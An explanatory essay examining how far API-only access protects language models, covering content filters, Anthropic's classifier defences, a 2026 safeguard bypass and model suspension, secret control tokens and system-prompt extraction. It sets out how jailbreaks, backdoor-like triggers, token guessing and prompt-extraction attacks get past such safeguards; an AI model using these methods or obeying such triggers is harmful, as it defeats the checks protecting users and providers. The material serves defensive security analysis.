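# Limits of API-only access as a security boundary for language models

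## How a language model is served through an API

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its responses depend on its architecture, which is the plan of its calculations, and its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The weights are stored in a very large computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Many developers keep that file on their own servers and sell the model's answers. A user who sends requests through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for communication between programs, and receives replies but never the weights has API-only access. A user who has the weights in a form they can run and change has direct access.

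Developers rely on API-only access partly as a security measure. It protects some things well and others hardly at all, depending on what the provider's servers do between receiving a prompt and returning a response.

### From GPT-2 to "structured access"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the uses the company feared. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of the size, followed it in May with one of 345 million weights, and shared the larger versions with selected partners. It called this a staged release, in which a family of models comes out gradually so that people can study the effects of each stage before the next. OpenAI later told a US government agency that it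 had released the full weights after observing no significant misuse (*OpenAI's comment to the NTIA on open model weights*, 2024). MIT Technology Review reported that the company considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own servers and gave approved customers a "text in, text out" interface. In the post *OpenAI API*, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this. Sales would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such large models anyway, and the company could respond to misuse more easily because it could still adjust access after release. Only the third reason concerns security, since the first two would apply equally to a harmless model.

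In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this practice and gave a theory of it. A model is both a tool and a file that people can copy, but a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane defines structured access by two kinds of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, while modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by changing the model or building another like it. By this definition, GPT-3 was an early case of structured access and GPT-2 was not, since anyone who downloaded a GPT-2 model could do anything with it.

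### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a pupil types a geometry question into a homework app. The company behind the app has no model of its own, so the app forwards the question to a model provider's API. The provider's servers handle everything from then until the reply arrives.

The request includes an API key, a long string that identifies the account to bill. The server checks the key and may count the request against a quota. The key belongs to the app's developer, so the provider can use it to identify the company but not the pupil using the app.

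An input filter then checks the prompt. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, separate classifier models rate each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-step severity scale, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. If a rating reaches the blocking threshold, the caller gets an error message instead of an answer.

The server then puts a system prompt in front of the pupil's question. This text comes from the provider or the app's developer, and the pupil normally does not see it. Early GPT-3 applications used crude templates for this. Shevlane describes one that contained two mathematics questions with their answers, a question about a presidential election answered with a refusal, and a blank for the user's question. The developer hoped that the model would continue the pattern and refuse any question that wasn't about mathematics.

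Current models learn in training to tell instructions apart by role. The server marks each message with role markers, which are reserved symbols that show where the message begins, whose it is and where it ends. People who use a model through an API never handle this formatting themselves. *OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the scheme for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. When instructions conflict, the system message outranks the developer's message, which outranks the user's. But text from the provider, the developer and the user all ends up in one sequence. The model learned the ranking in training, and no separate software enforces it.

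The model works on numbers, so the server splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from the handbook of Modular, a company that makes software for running models, GPT-5's tokenizer splits "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." into ten tokens, where "The" has the number 976 and the full stop has the number 13. Each role marker is also its own token.

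The server uses the model's weights to compute an answer in two phases, which *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) calls prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as input for the next. The server stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. As *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) explains, the server also processes tokens from several requests in a single pass to make better use of the hardware, so different customers' requests share a machine.

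What a pass yields is a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. These are the logits. The server turns them into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less adventurous. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at $T = 1$ would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T = 0.5$ the first token's share would rise to 87%. The server then draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and the loop continues until the model produces a token that means "end" or the answer reaches a length limit.

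Sampling takes very little code, so withholding that code does little to restrict the use of a model. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the sampling code, which generates the words. As Shevlane points out, users could find substitutes online.

Many models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. The gpt-oss format puts this reasoning in a separate channel. OpenAI advises developers not to show it to end users, because OpenAI did not train the reasoning to meet the same safety standards as the final answer.

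An output filter checks the answer. If the app asked for the whole reply at once, a blocked answer usually arrives empty, with a note that the filter stopped it. If the app asked for the text as it is written, the pupil may read the opening sentences before the filter stops the rest. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered and attaches an error notice for the developer. That is a reasonable choice for a business whose customers expect answers, but it means that some answers can reach the pupil unchecked.

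The server then sends back the reply with some added data. *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's walk through a widely used open-source serving program, lists the reason the answer ended, a count of tokens and, where the interface offers them, logprobs (the logarithms of the token probabilities). The service usually keeps some record of the exchange. The filter checks one exchange at a time, while Microsoft's abuse monitoring looks for recurring content and behaviour that suggest misuse.

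| Step on the server | What reaches the user |
|---|---|
| Identity check | Acceptance or an error |
| Input filter | An error, if it blocks the prompt |
| System prompt and role markers | Nothing, by design |
| Division into tokens | A token count |
| Computation with the weights | Nothing directly, though the user can time it |
| Logits | Nothing, or the probabilities of some tokens |
| Sampling | The chosen tokens, as text |
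| Output filter | The reason the answer ended |
| Log | Nothing |

### Three levels of access

The simplest service takes text and returns text. Many providers offer additional features, such as token probabilities, which let a developer measure how strongly the model favoured one word over another. Some interfaces also let the developer write the first words of the reply, which the model then continues. This works because the server's sequence ends with a marker that opens the model's message, and the model processes words placed after that marker in the same way as words it has produced itself.

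A provider can also offer fine-tuning through an API, which is additional training that changes a finished model's weights. In its first API announcement, OpenAI offered to train on customers' own examples. The customer uploads data, the provider runs the training, and the changed model answers through the same API, so the customer influences the weights without ever holding them. Shevlane describes this as modification at arm's length and proposes that the developer vet each change.

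With direct access, the user runs the model without a provider, reads every logit, writes the system message and decides whether to use a filter. The hardware cost varies widely. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta published, needs at least eight top-end Nvidia chips, costing about $200,000 without servers, even when its weights are rounded to take up less memory. A small model derived from the Chinese system DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer. Users can also rent hardware by the hour.

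These levels describe the access a particular user has, and the same model can be available at more than one level. Solaiman and colleagues also list an API price of $5 per million input tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights can be downloaded. An API customer's requests go through a server and its filters, as with any other model served this way, but the customer can avoid those filters by downloading the weights and running the model independently.

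### Where the boundary runs

A security boundary is meant to stop parties on one side from reading or doing certain things on the other. A proper description of one states who is on each side, what the boundary protects, and what must be true for it to hold. *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* lists the security boundaries in Windows. One is meant to stop users of the same computer from reading or tampering with each other's data without authorisation.

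The same document lists things that people mistake for security boundaries, including the separation between a Windows administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Administrators control the machine and can switch off its protections, so Microsoft does not promise to keep them out of the kernel. Someone who runs a language model's weights on their own computer is in the same position as an administrator.

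The security boundary around a hosted model separates the provider and its staff, code and hardware from customers, the customers' own users, and intruders without an account. It protects the weights from being read or altered. It also protects the provider's control over each answer, keeps text such as the system prompt hidden, and keeps each customer's conversations private from other customers.

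These protections differ in strength. The separation between a user and the weights file is a security boundary in Microsoft's sense. Because an instruction in a system prompt shares a token sequence with the user's message it is meant to govern, it is closer to what Microsoft calls a defense-in-depth feature, which makes an attack harder but has limits by design.

In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cryptographic system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. It comes from the second of six principles for military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, which required that an enemy be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon restated it as "the enemy knows the system." Designers may still keep their methods secret, but security should not depend on that secrecy. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*,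 argues more broadly that every secret in any security system is a possible point of failure, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

An API key is easy to replace if it leaks, since the provider can cancel it and issue another in minutes. A system prompt is also easy to rewrite, but it goes into the model with every request, alongside text that the user controls. A control token, a string or symbol that the model has been trained to treat as a switch for some behaviour, may be as short as an API key but is harder to replace because it is built into the model. The weights are the hardest to replace. OpenAI put the cost of creating highly capable models at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a provider cannot disable leaked weights by issuing new ones.

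### Seven assumptions

How far API-only access protects a model depends on seven conditions, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

- *Custody assumption:* outsiders do not possess the weights. A bakery that sells bread and keeps its recipe in the safe depends on nobody having a copy of the recipe.
- *Mediation assumption:* every request and every answer passes through the provider's code. A pharmacist can check prescriptions only if there is no other way to the shelves.
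- *Secrecy assumption:* what the provider hides, including control tokens, reasoning and architecture, stays unknown to users. The code for a shop's alarm is useful until a customer watches someone type it in.
- *Copying assumption:* the answers users receive are not enough to reproduce the model's abilities. A restaurant counts on its regulars not being able to cook the soup at home after tasting it often enough.
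- *Alteration assumption:* users cannot change how the model behaves by changing its weights. A car-hire firm lets customers drive the car and expects them to leave the engine alone.
- *Identity assumption:* the provider knows who is sending requests and can exclude them. A library that bars a borrower needs that person not to return with a friend's card.
- *Scarcity assumption:* no model of comparable ability can be downloaded. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell fireworks to a child achieves little if a box of them stands free for the taking across the street.

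## What keeping the weights on a server protects

The case for API-only access rests mainly on two of the seven assumptions, custody and mediation. If custody holds, outsiders cannot perform some operations on the model at all. The provider can act on every request if mediation holds, but mediation depends on custody, because people who have the weights no longer need to send requests.

### Operations that need the weights

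Keeping the weights on a server prevents users from computing the model's gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in each adjustable number would change the result. Engineers use gradients to adjust the weights during training, but the same calculation can be run on the prompt to find which changes of wording would make a chosen answer more likely. The calculation passes through every layer of the model, so it needs the weights. A user with API-only access has to change the wording, send the prompt again and compare the replies, and can learn little from a refusal about whether the new wording came closer to producing the chosen answer.

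Keeping the weights on a server protects a model less when similar models are public. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used the gradients of downloadable models to create attack prompts, and found that some of them also worked on hosted models.

Outsiders also cannot read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the prompt and the logits. Researchers who have access to them can look for patterns that accompany a harmful request before the model writes anything. Outsiders cannot retrain the model either. Shevlane points out that a user who has the weights can train in a dangerous ability that the developer deliberately left out. These protections last only as long as nobody steals the weights.

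### Control over each request

Shevlane compares a hosted model to a laboratory that prints DNA to order. Because customers receive the DNA but not the printer, the laboratory can screen each order for sequences that might help someone make a biological weapon. The alternative is to choose which information about a technology to publish. Shevlane argues that there is no right amount to publish when a technology has both good and bad uses, because anyone who learns enough to use it can use it for any purpose.

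A provider that keeps the weights on its own server can allow some uses of a model and forbid others. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. The same weights can do all of these things, so the distinction depended entirely on OpenAI's rules and its ability to monitor customers and cut them off. A provider can also set quotas and give some customers more access than others.

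Most of these controls work only if the provider can recognise a bad request among millions of ordinary ones.

### Classifiers around a model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built filters to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards, and has published unusually detailed tests of these filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. They reasoned that a novice would need correct and detailed answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that works only once would not help much.

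The method starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes sample questions and answers, some allowed by the rules and some not. The team then has these translated, paraphrased and disguised in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. The input classifier judges the prompt. After each token of the answer, the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the server stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. The company can cover a new danger by editing the rules and retraining the classifiers, without changing the main model's weights.

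Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No one got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. The team then built an improved version and tested it mainly with automated attacks. It refused over 95% of these, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed for answers by 23.7%. The estimated 4,700 hours were therefore spent attacking the prototype, not the version that added few refusals.

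The design classified the prompt and the answer separately, although the meaning of an answer can depend on the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This took about 50% more computing than the old pair, so a classifier that needs less computing first screens every exchange and passes on any that look suspicious. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at this stage because they only lead to a second check, which the user doesn't notice.

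In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a short formula applied to the model's own activations:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1%. Keeping the weights on the server also makes the probe harder to evade, since an attacker without them cannot calculate how a change in the prompt would change the activations.

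When the team ran this system on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or about one in 2,000. Among human testers' attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted as "high-risk vulnerabilities" those that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
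| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Two-stage system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The last row is based on a single vulnerability. At the rate in the row above, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is hardly evidence of an improvement. Even at the first system's rate, the average would be 3.7, and if the attempts were independent, there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The saving in cost is much better established than the last gain in strength. Skilled attackers have sometimes defeated filters of this kind.

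### Two attempts at recall

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the effect as a global kill switch that worked within hours. The mediation assumption held in this episode, since Anthropic could stop everyone, but the identity assumption failed because the company could not pick out the people the order covered.

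The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. How much this mattered is disputed. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a narrow finding about minor flaws that were already known. The company later reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, attackers lost very little when Fable was withdrawn.

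The fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, the server sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

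Monitoring was part of the same defence. Anthropic required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attacks and shut them down. It acknowledged that this policy hurt it with customers. Controls of this kind depend on the provider seeing what people type, so people who type something harmless lose privacy too.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it could not delete or disable the copies on people's own disks. Shevlane had written a year earlier that whoever gives out information cannot later revoke it, and that a chosen group of recipients may pass it on. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that models with downloadable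 weights "cannot be recalled" once released. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also says that developers lose control at the moment of publication.

Meta and Anthropic both tried to limit a model to people they trusted. Meta gave researchers LLaMA's files, whereas Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos as a running service and could end that access without anyone's cooperation. Ending access does not take back a model's outputs, however, and users kept whatever Fable had written for them between June 9 and June 12.

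The power to switch a model off also worries people who would rather not depend on whoever holds it. Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, and replies that publishing a model would not distribute that power, because each person would gain the freedom to use the model but no say over how others used it. To share the power, governments or independent bodies would have to take part in decisions about access. This is a good answer to who should make the rules, but it does less for a business whose software stops working when the model is switched off. Solaiman and colleagues observe that people who run a model on their own hardware can count on keeping the same version.

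### A safe model, a safe service and safe weights

People often call a hosted model "safe" without saying which of three things they mean: that the model would not do serious harm even without safeguards around it, that harmful answers do not reach users through the API, or that the weights are safe from theft and copying. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates the corresponding defences in Google DeepMind's plan against misuse. Training a model to refuse changes the model, monitoring and access restrictions belong to the system around it, and securing the weights is a third task.

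Fable and Mythos show how far the first two claims can diverge. Both used the same model, so any difference in what the general public and the selected partners could get came from the safeguards. The June repair made the Fable service stricter by adding a classifier, but it is not evidence that the underlying model had become less able to find software flaws.

A service can also fail even when its classifier works. During the first test of Constitutional Classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug in the software that delivered the answers, which retraining the classifier would not have fixed. Participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful text.

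Securing a model's weights is separate from making the model harmless. A developer can secure the weights of a model that answers every dangerous question, as Anthropic presumably did with the model that wrote the training examples for its classifiers. There is also little risk in publishing the weights of a model too weak to do serious harm.

Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that a system is safe from misuse. An "inability" argument relies on tests showing that the model lacks the dangerous skill. The other kind accepts that the model has the skill and relies on people having tried hard to get past the safeguards and failed. An inability argument can still hold if the weights leak, at least until someone trains the missing skill into the model. The second kind stops applying to anyone who gets the weights and runs them without the safeguards, so it depends on the provider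 keeping the weights secure.

### What customers and auditors cannot see

Keeping the weights on a server hides them from customers as well as attackers. A customer who pays for a named model gets text back and has to trust that this model wrote it. The company running the model could send some requests to a cheaper one and keep the difference. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to detect this, including statistical comparison of outputs, benchmark scores and token probabilities. They considered companies that substitute only on some requests, that recognise benchmark questions and use the advertised model for those, or that serve the right model with its weights rounded to save memory.

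Honest companies make detection harder, because they run the same model at different temperatures and with different hidden system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for this. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to score replies from the API. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ has a "surprisal" of $-\log p$, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. For each reply the auditor computes

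$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the advertised model would produce at that point. Replies that this model really wrote should mostly score near zero. Unusual but honest settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first picks the single temperature that brings the batch closest to zero overall. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3, and accuses the company only if there are more of them than honest settings would explain.

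TokenRhythm tested this on 26 services that appeared to be honest, each offering one of two downloadable models. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. To simulate cheating, TokenRhythm mixed real replies from cheaper models into those from the advertised model. When a tenth of the replies came from a substitute, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The test did worst when the substitute was an older release of the advertised model. In one combination, it never caught the older release when a tenth of the replies came from it, even with 400 requests. When a quarter did, the test caught it only 7% of the time with 200 requests.

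This test requires the advertised model's weights, though, so customers cannot use it on most closed models. It can expose a dishonest reseller of a public model, but a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI has no reference copy. An Anthropic customer would have learned that Opus 4.8 had answered a question meant for Fable only because Anthropic chose to announce it.

Keeping the weights on a server also limits outside auditors. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss faults that they could find with access to the weights, activations and gradients. With that access, they could run stronger attacks, look inside the model for the causes of bad behaviour, and retrain it to bring out abilities that it does not normally show. The same restriction stops attackers from doing these things, and an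 API provider cannot distinguish auditors from attackers by their queries alone.

Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide layers such as content filters and so give a false impression of how a model performs. If a harmful question gets no answer, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the model declined or a classifier blocked it. The audit is then evidence of how the service behaved on the day of the test, but provides little evidence of how the same model would behave after a leak.

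Shevlane suggests giving approved researchers deeper access if they promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Auditors could also inspect the model's internals without receiving the weights, by sending the developer a program to run and getting back the results. They would still have to trust that the developer ran the program on the model its customers use. Cai and colleagues suggest a possible remedy, trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can issue a signed statement of which software is running inside them. A provider could use one to prove which model answered while keeping the weights secret, but the model would run somewhat slower, and customers cannot make the provider adopt the hardware.

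## Secret control tokens and what they can enforce

A provider that handles every request can choose how the model should behave on each one. It can write instructions in the system prompt, send the request to a different model, or add a control token that the model has learned to associate with a particular behaviour. Users who don't know the token should be unable to choose the behaviour themselves, so control tokens depend on the token staying secret as well as on the provider handling every request.

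### One model with three modes

*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built from Qwen3-8B, a downloadable model with about 8 billion weights. In its constructive mode, the model answers helpfully but steers dangerous questions towards something safe, while in its refusing mode it declines them. The unfiltered mode ignores safety rules so that the developer's own testers can study its answers for weaknesses. Companies often maintain a separate model for each of these purposes, which costs more.

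Each mode has its own "magic token", a random string of eight lowercase letters and digits. The server writes the token into the system prompt, where users do not see it. For example, if an input filter rates a prompt as high-risk, the server can insert the token for the refusing mode.

Qwen3-8B wrote its own training examples. Si and colleagues had it produce three answers to each of about 11,000 English questions, one for each mode. They paired every answer with the matching token, added about 40,000 ordinary chat examples, and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. The training minimises

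$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log p(y^{b} \mid x, b; \theta)$$

where $x$ is a question, $b$ is the mode given by the token, $y^{b}$ is the example answer for that mode, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each term is the surprisal of one example answer. The same question appears with three different answers, and only the token shows which one comes next, so the model has to use the token to predict them well.

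After one round of this training, the constructive mode scored 97.55 out of 100 on five English safety tests, close to the 97.58 of a model that went through two rounds to learn a single mode. Si and colleagues then repeated the tests with each token and had a classifier label the answers.

| Token inserted | Constructive answers | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
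| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The unfiltered token works better than the 67.8% rate suggests, because some of the test questions have no harmful answer. On HarmBench, a set of 300 harmful requests, the rate was 87%. The refusing token also did better on HarmBench, refusing 98% of the requests.

Even so, a token only makes a behaviour likely. A server can guarantee a refusal by returning a fixed message without running the model.

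Si and colleagues also measured how far apart the modes are inside the model. They took the logits for the first token of each answer, grouped them by the classifier's label, and computed for each answer

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}}$$

where $a(i)$ is the average distance to answers in the same group and $b(i)$ the average distance to the nearest other group. A value near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a value near 0 means that the groups overlap. The average was 0.131, compared with 0.033 for the original Qwen3-8B. Si and colleagues describe the modes as well separated, but 0.131 is still much closer to overlap than to separation.

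### What happens without the right token

Si and colleagues next tested a second model, trained on both English and Chinese examples. They replaced its token with a random string in one run and left out the system prompt in another. They gave each answer two points if it was safe and constructive, one if it was a refusal and none if it was harmful, then converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100.

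| Condition | English score | Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive token | 97.45 | 95.13 |
| No system prompt | 93.97 | 91.51 |
| Random token | 90.83 | 88.27 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | 78.29 | 73.66 |

Si and colleagues call this a safe fallback, and it is safer than the original model but less safe than the constructive mode. The fallback also did worse with a random token than with no system prompt, so it is weakest when the server sends the wrong token.

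Refusals also lower these scores, so we can't tell from them alone how many answers were harmful. If $h$ is the percentage of harmful answers and $r$ the percentage of refusals, the shortfall from 100 is $h + r/2$. With a random token, the English shortfall is 9.17, which could mean 9.17% harmful answers and no refusals, or no harmful answers and about 18% refusals. With the constructive token, at most 2.55% of answers were harmful.

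This model still answers when given the wrong token, but its safety falls somewhere between that of the intended mode and that of the original model. Users can't normally edit the system prompt, so the most likely cause of a wrong token is a mistake by the provider, such as leaving an old token on a server after retraining the model. The provider would get no error message.

Other designs make the restricted state the default. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse medical questions unless the system prompt contained a key of ten random tokens. Anyone without the key is therefore refused, including an authorised doctor who omits it. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses keys to select adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. A wrong or missing key selects a secure adapter, which makes private training data much harder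 to extract. Si and colleagues could have done something similar by also training on examples with unknown strings and with no string, all paired with constructive answers or refusals.

### How long guessing would take

Each of the eight characters can be any of 26 letters or 10 digits, so there are

$$36^8 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{12}$$

possible strings, or about 2.8 trillion. That is equivalent to a random number of 41 bits. At 100 tries a second, working through all of them would take roughly 900 years, and an attacker would find the right one after about 450 on average. If each request cost a thousandth of a cent, the full search would cost about $28 million.

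Those figures depend heavily on the provider's rate limits, which slow the search. A computer that could test strings without going through an API would finish far sooner. Forty-one bits is short by cryptographic standards, where keys of 128 bits or more are normal. The provider's logs would also probably reveal an account that sent random strings all day.

The estimate also assumes that a token works when a user types it. Si and colleagues put their tokens only in the system prompt and did not test one in a user's message. If the model ignores tokens there, guessing them is useless. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the model would ignore them, since it found that the position of other trained triggers in the prompt made very little difference.

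### Near misses

Password-checking software compares the input with a stored record and rejects it if one character is wrong. A language model instead converts the string into tokens and then into long lists of numbers, and similar inputs often lead to similar outputs. The training objective has terms only for the three real tokens, so the model never learned what to do with a string that is almost right.

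Most of the evidence about near misses comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a trigger phrase. A secret control token is technically much the same thing, and Liu and colleagues describe their own key as a backdoor trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a fixed hostile sentence in response to a five-token trigger, then tested them with random subsets of those tokens. In a small version of Google's Gemma 3, a single token activated the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. These differences showed no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a provider would have to test its own model.

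A trigger's success can depend heavily on the order of its tokens. *BadEngram* (2026) planted a backdoor in a model's memory component and reports that the exact trigger worked 96.6% of the time, its first five tokens alone 79.75%, and the full trigger in reverse order 0.12%.

The choice of string matters too. *Identity Lock* (2025) trained models to work only after a wake word. When the wake word was an ordinary word, synonyms unlocked the model almost every time, but invented words mostly kept it locked. This favours random strings like those of Si and colleagues, although their shortness may be a weakness. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) tested triggers on Qwen3-8B, the model Si and colleagues started from. Long, structured phrases activated the trained behaviour 94–95% of the time, and the behaviour appeared in at most 18% of cases without them. With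 short medical phrases as triggers, the behaviour appeared 28–29% of the time even when the phrase was absent.

If any string with the right first five characters worked as well as the whole token, an attacker would have about 60 million beginnings to try, which would take a week at 100 tries a second. Nobody has shown that the magic tokens behave like this. In the random-token test, at most about 9% of English answers were harmful, far below the rate for the unfiltered token. That is some reassurance, but a random string shares almost nothing with the real token, so the test is weak evidence about strings that match only part of it.

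Liu and colleagues' conclusion that their model requires an exact match has the same gap. The model refused all thirty random keys they tried, ten at each of three lengths. This is good evidence that a lucky guess would fail, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a key with one token missing. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), whose keys rearrange a model's weights, did test partial keys and found that even 90% of a key gave almost no access.

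### Whether hidden system prompts stay hidden

An attacker doesn't need to guess a token that has leaked. An employee, a log, a configuration file or the model itself, which receives the token with every request, could expose it. Si and colleagues protect their tokens in the same way as the rest of a system prompt, so the track record of hidden system prompts is a fair guide to how well the tokens will stay secret.

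Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, had an AI agent question 41 commercial models about their instructions. They counted an attempt as successful if a model's descriptions agreed closely with each other, and all 41 models passed. Agreement is a weak test because a model can be consistently wrong about itself. Eleven models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were word for word, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest. A model could have learned to say that in training, without any hidden prompt.

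The better evidence comes from prompts whose real text is known. Zheng and colleagues scored similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their version of the Grok 4.1 Fast prompt scored 0.89 against the text its developer, xAI, had published. Their version of the prompt for one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 0.94 against text that others had recovered from the software itself.

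They also put known prompts into four leading models and tried three levels of defence. With no defence, the average similarity was 0.719. An instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it only to 0.676, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the score rose slightly. A long description of known attacks and how to respond to them lowered the average to 0.587. A provider should therefore expect determined users to learn roughly what its system prompt contains.

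Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested an older attack on 150 system prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. The attack recovered less as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and even less when the service showed users only the final answer. Their own method reversed part of this decline. Some of the real prompts in the test came from public collections of leaked prompts, a sign that such prompts often leak.

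Li and colleagues also show that some similarity scores can be very misleading. They tested an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version that told the agent to refuse these tasks scored 59 on a common measure of word overlap, while a correct paraphrase scored 2.5.

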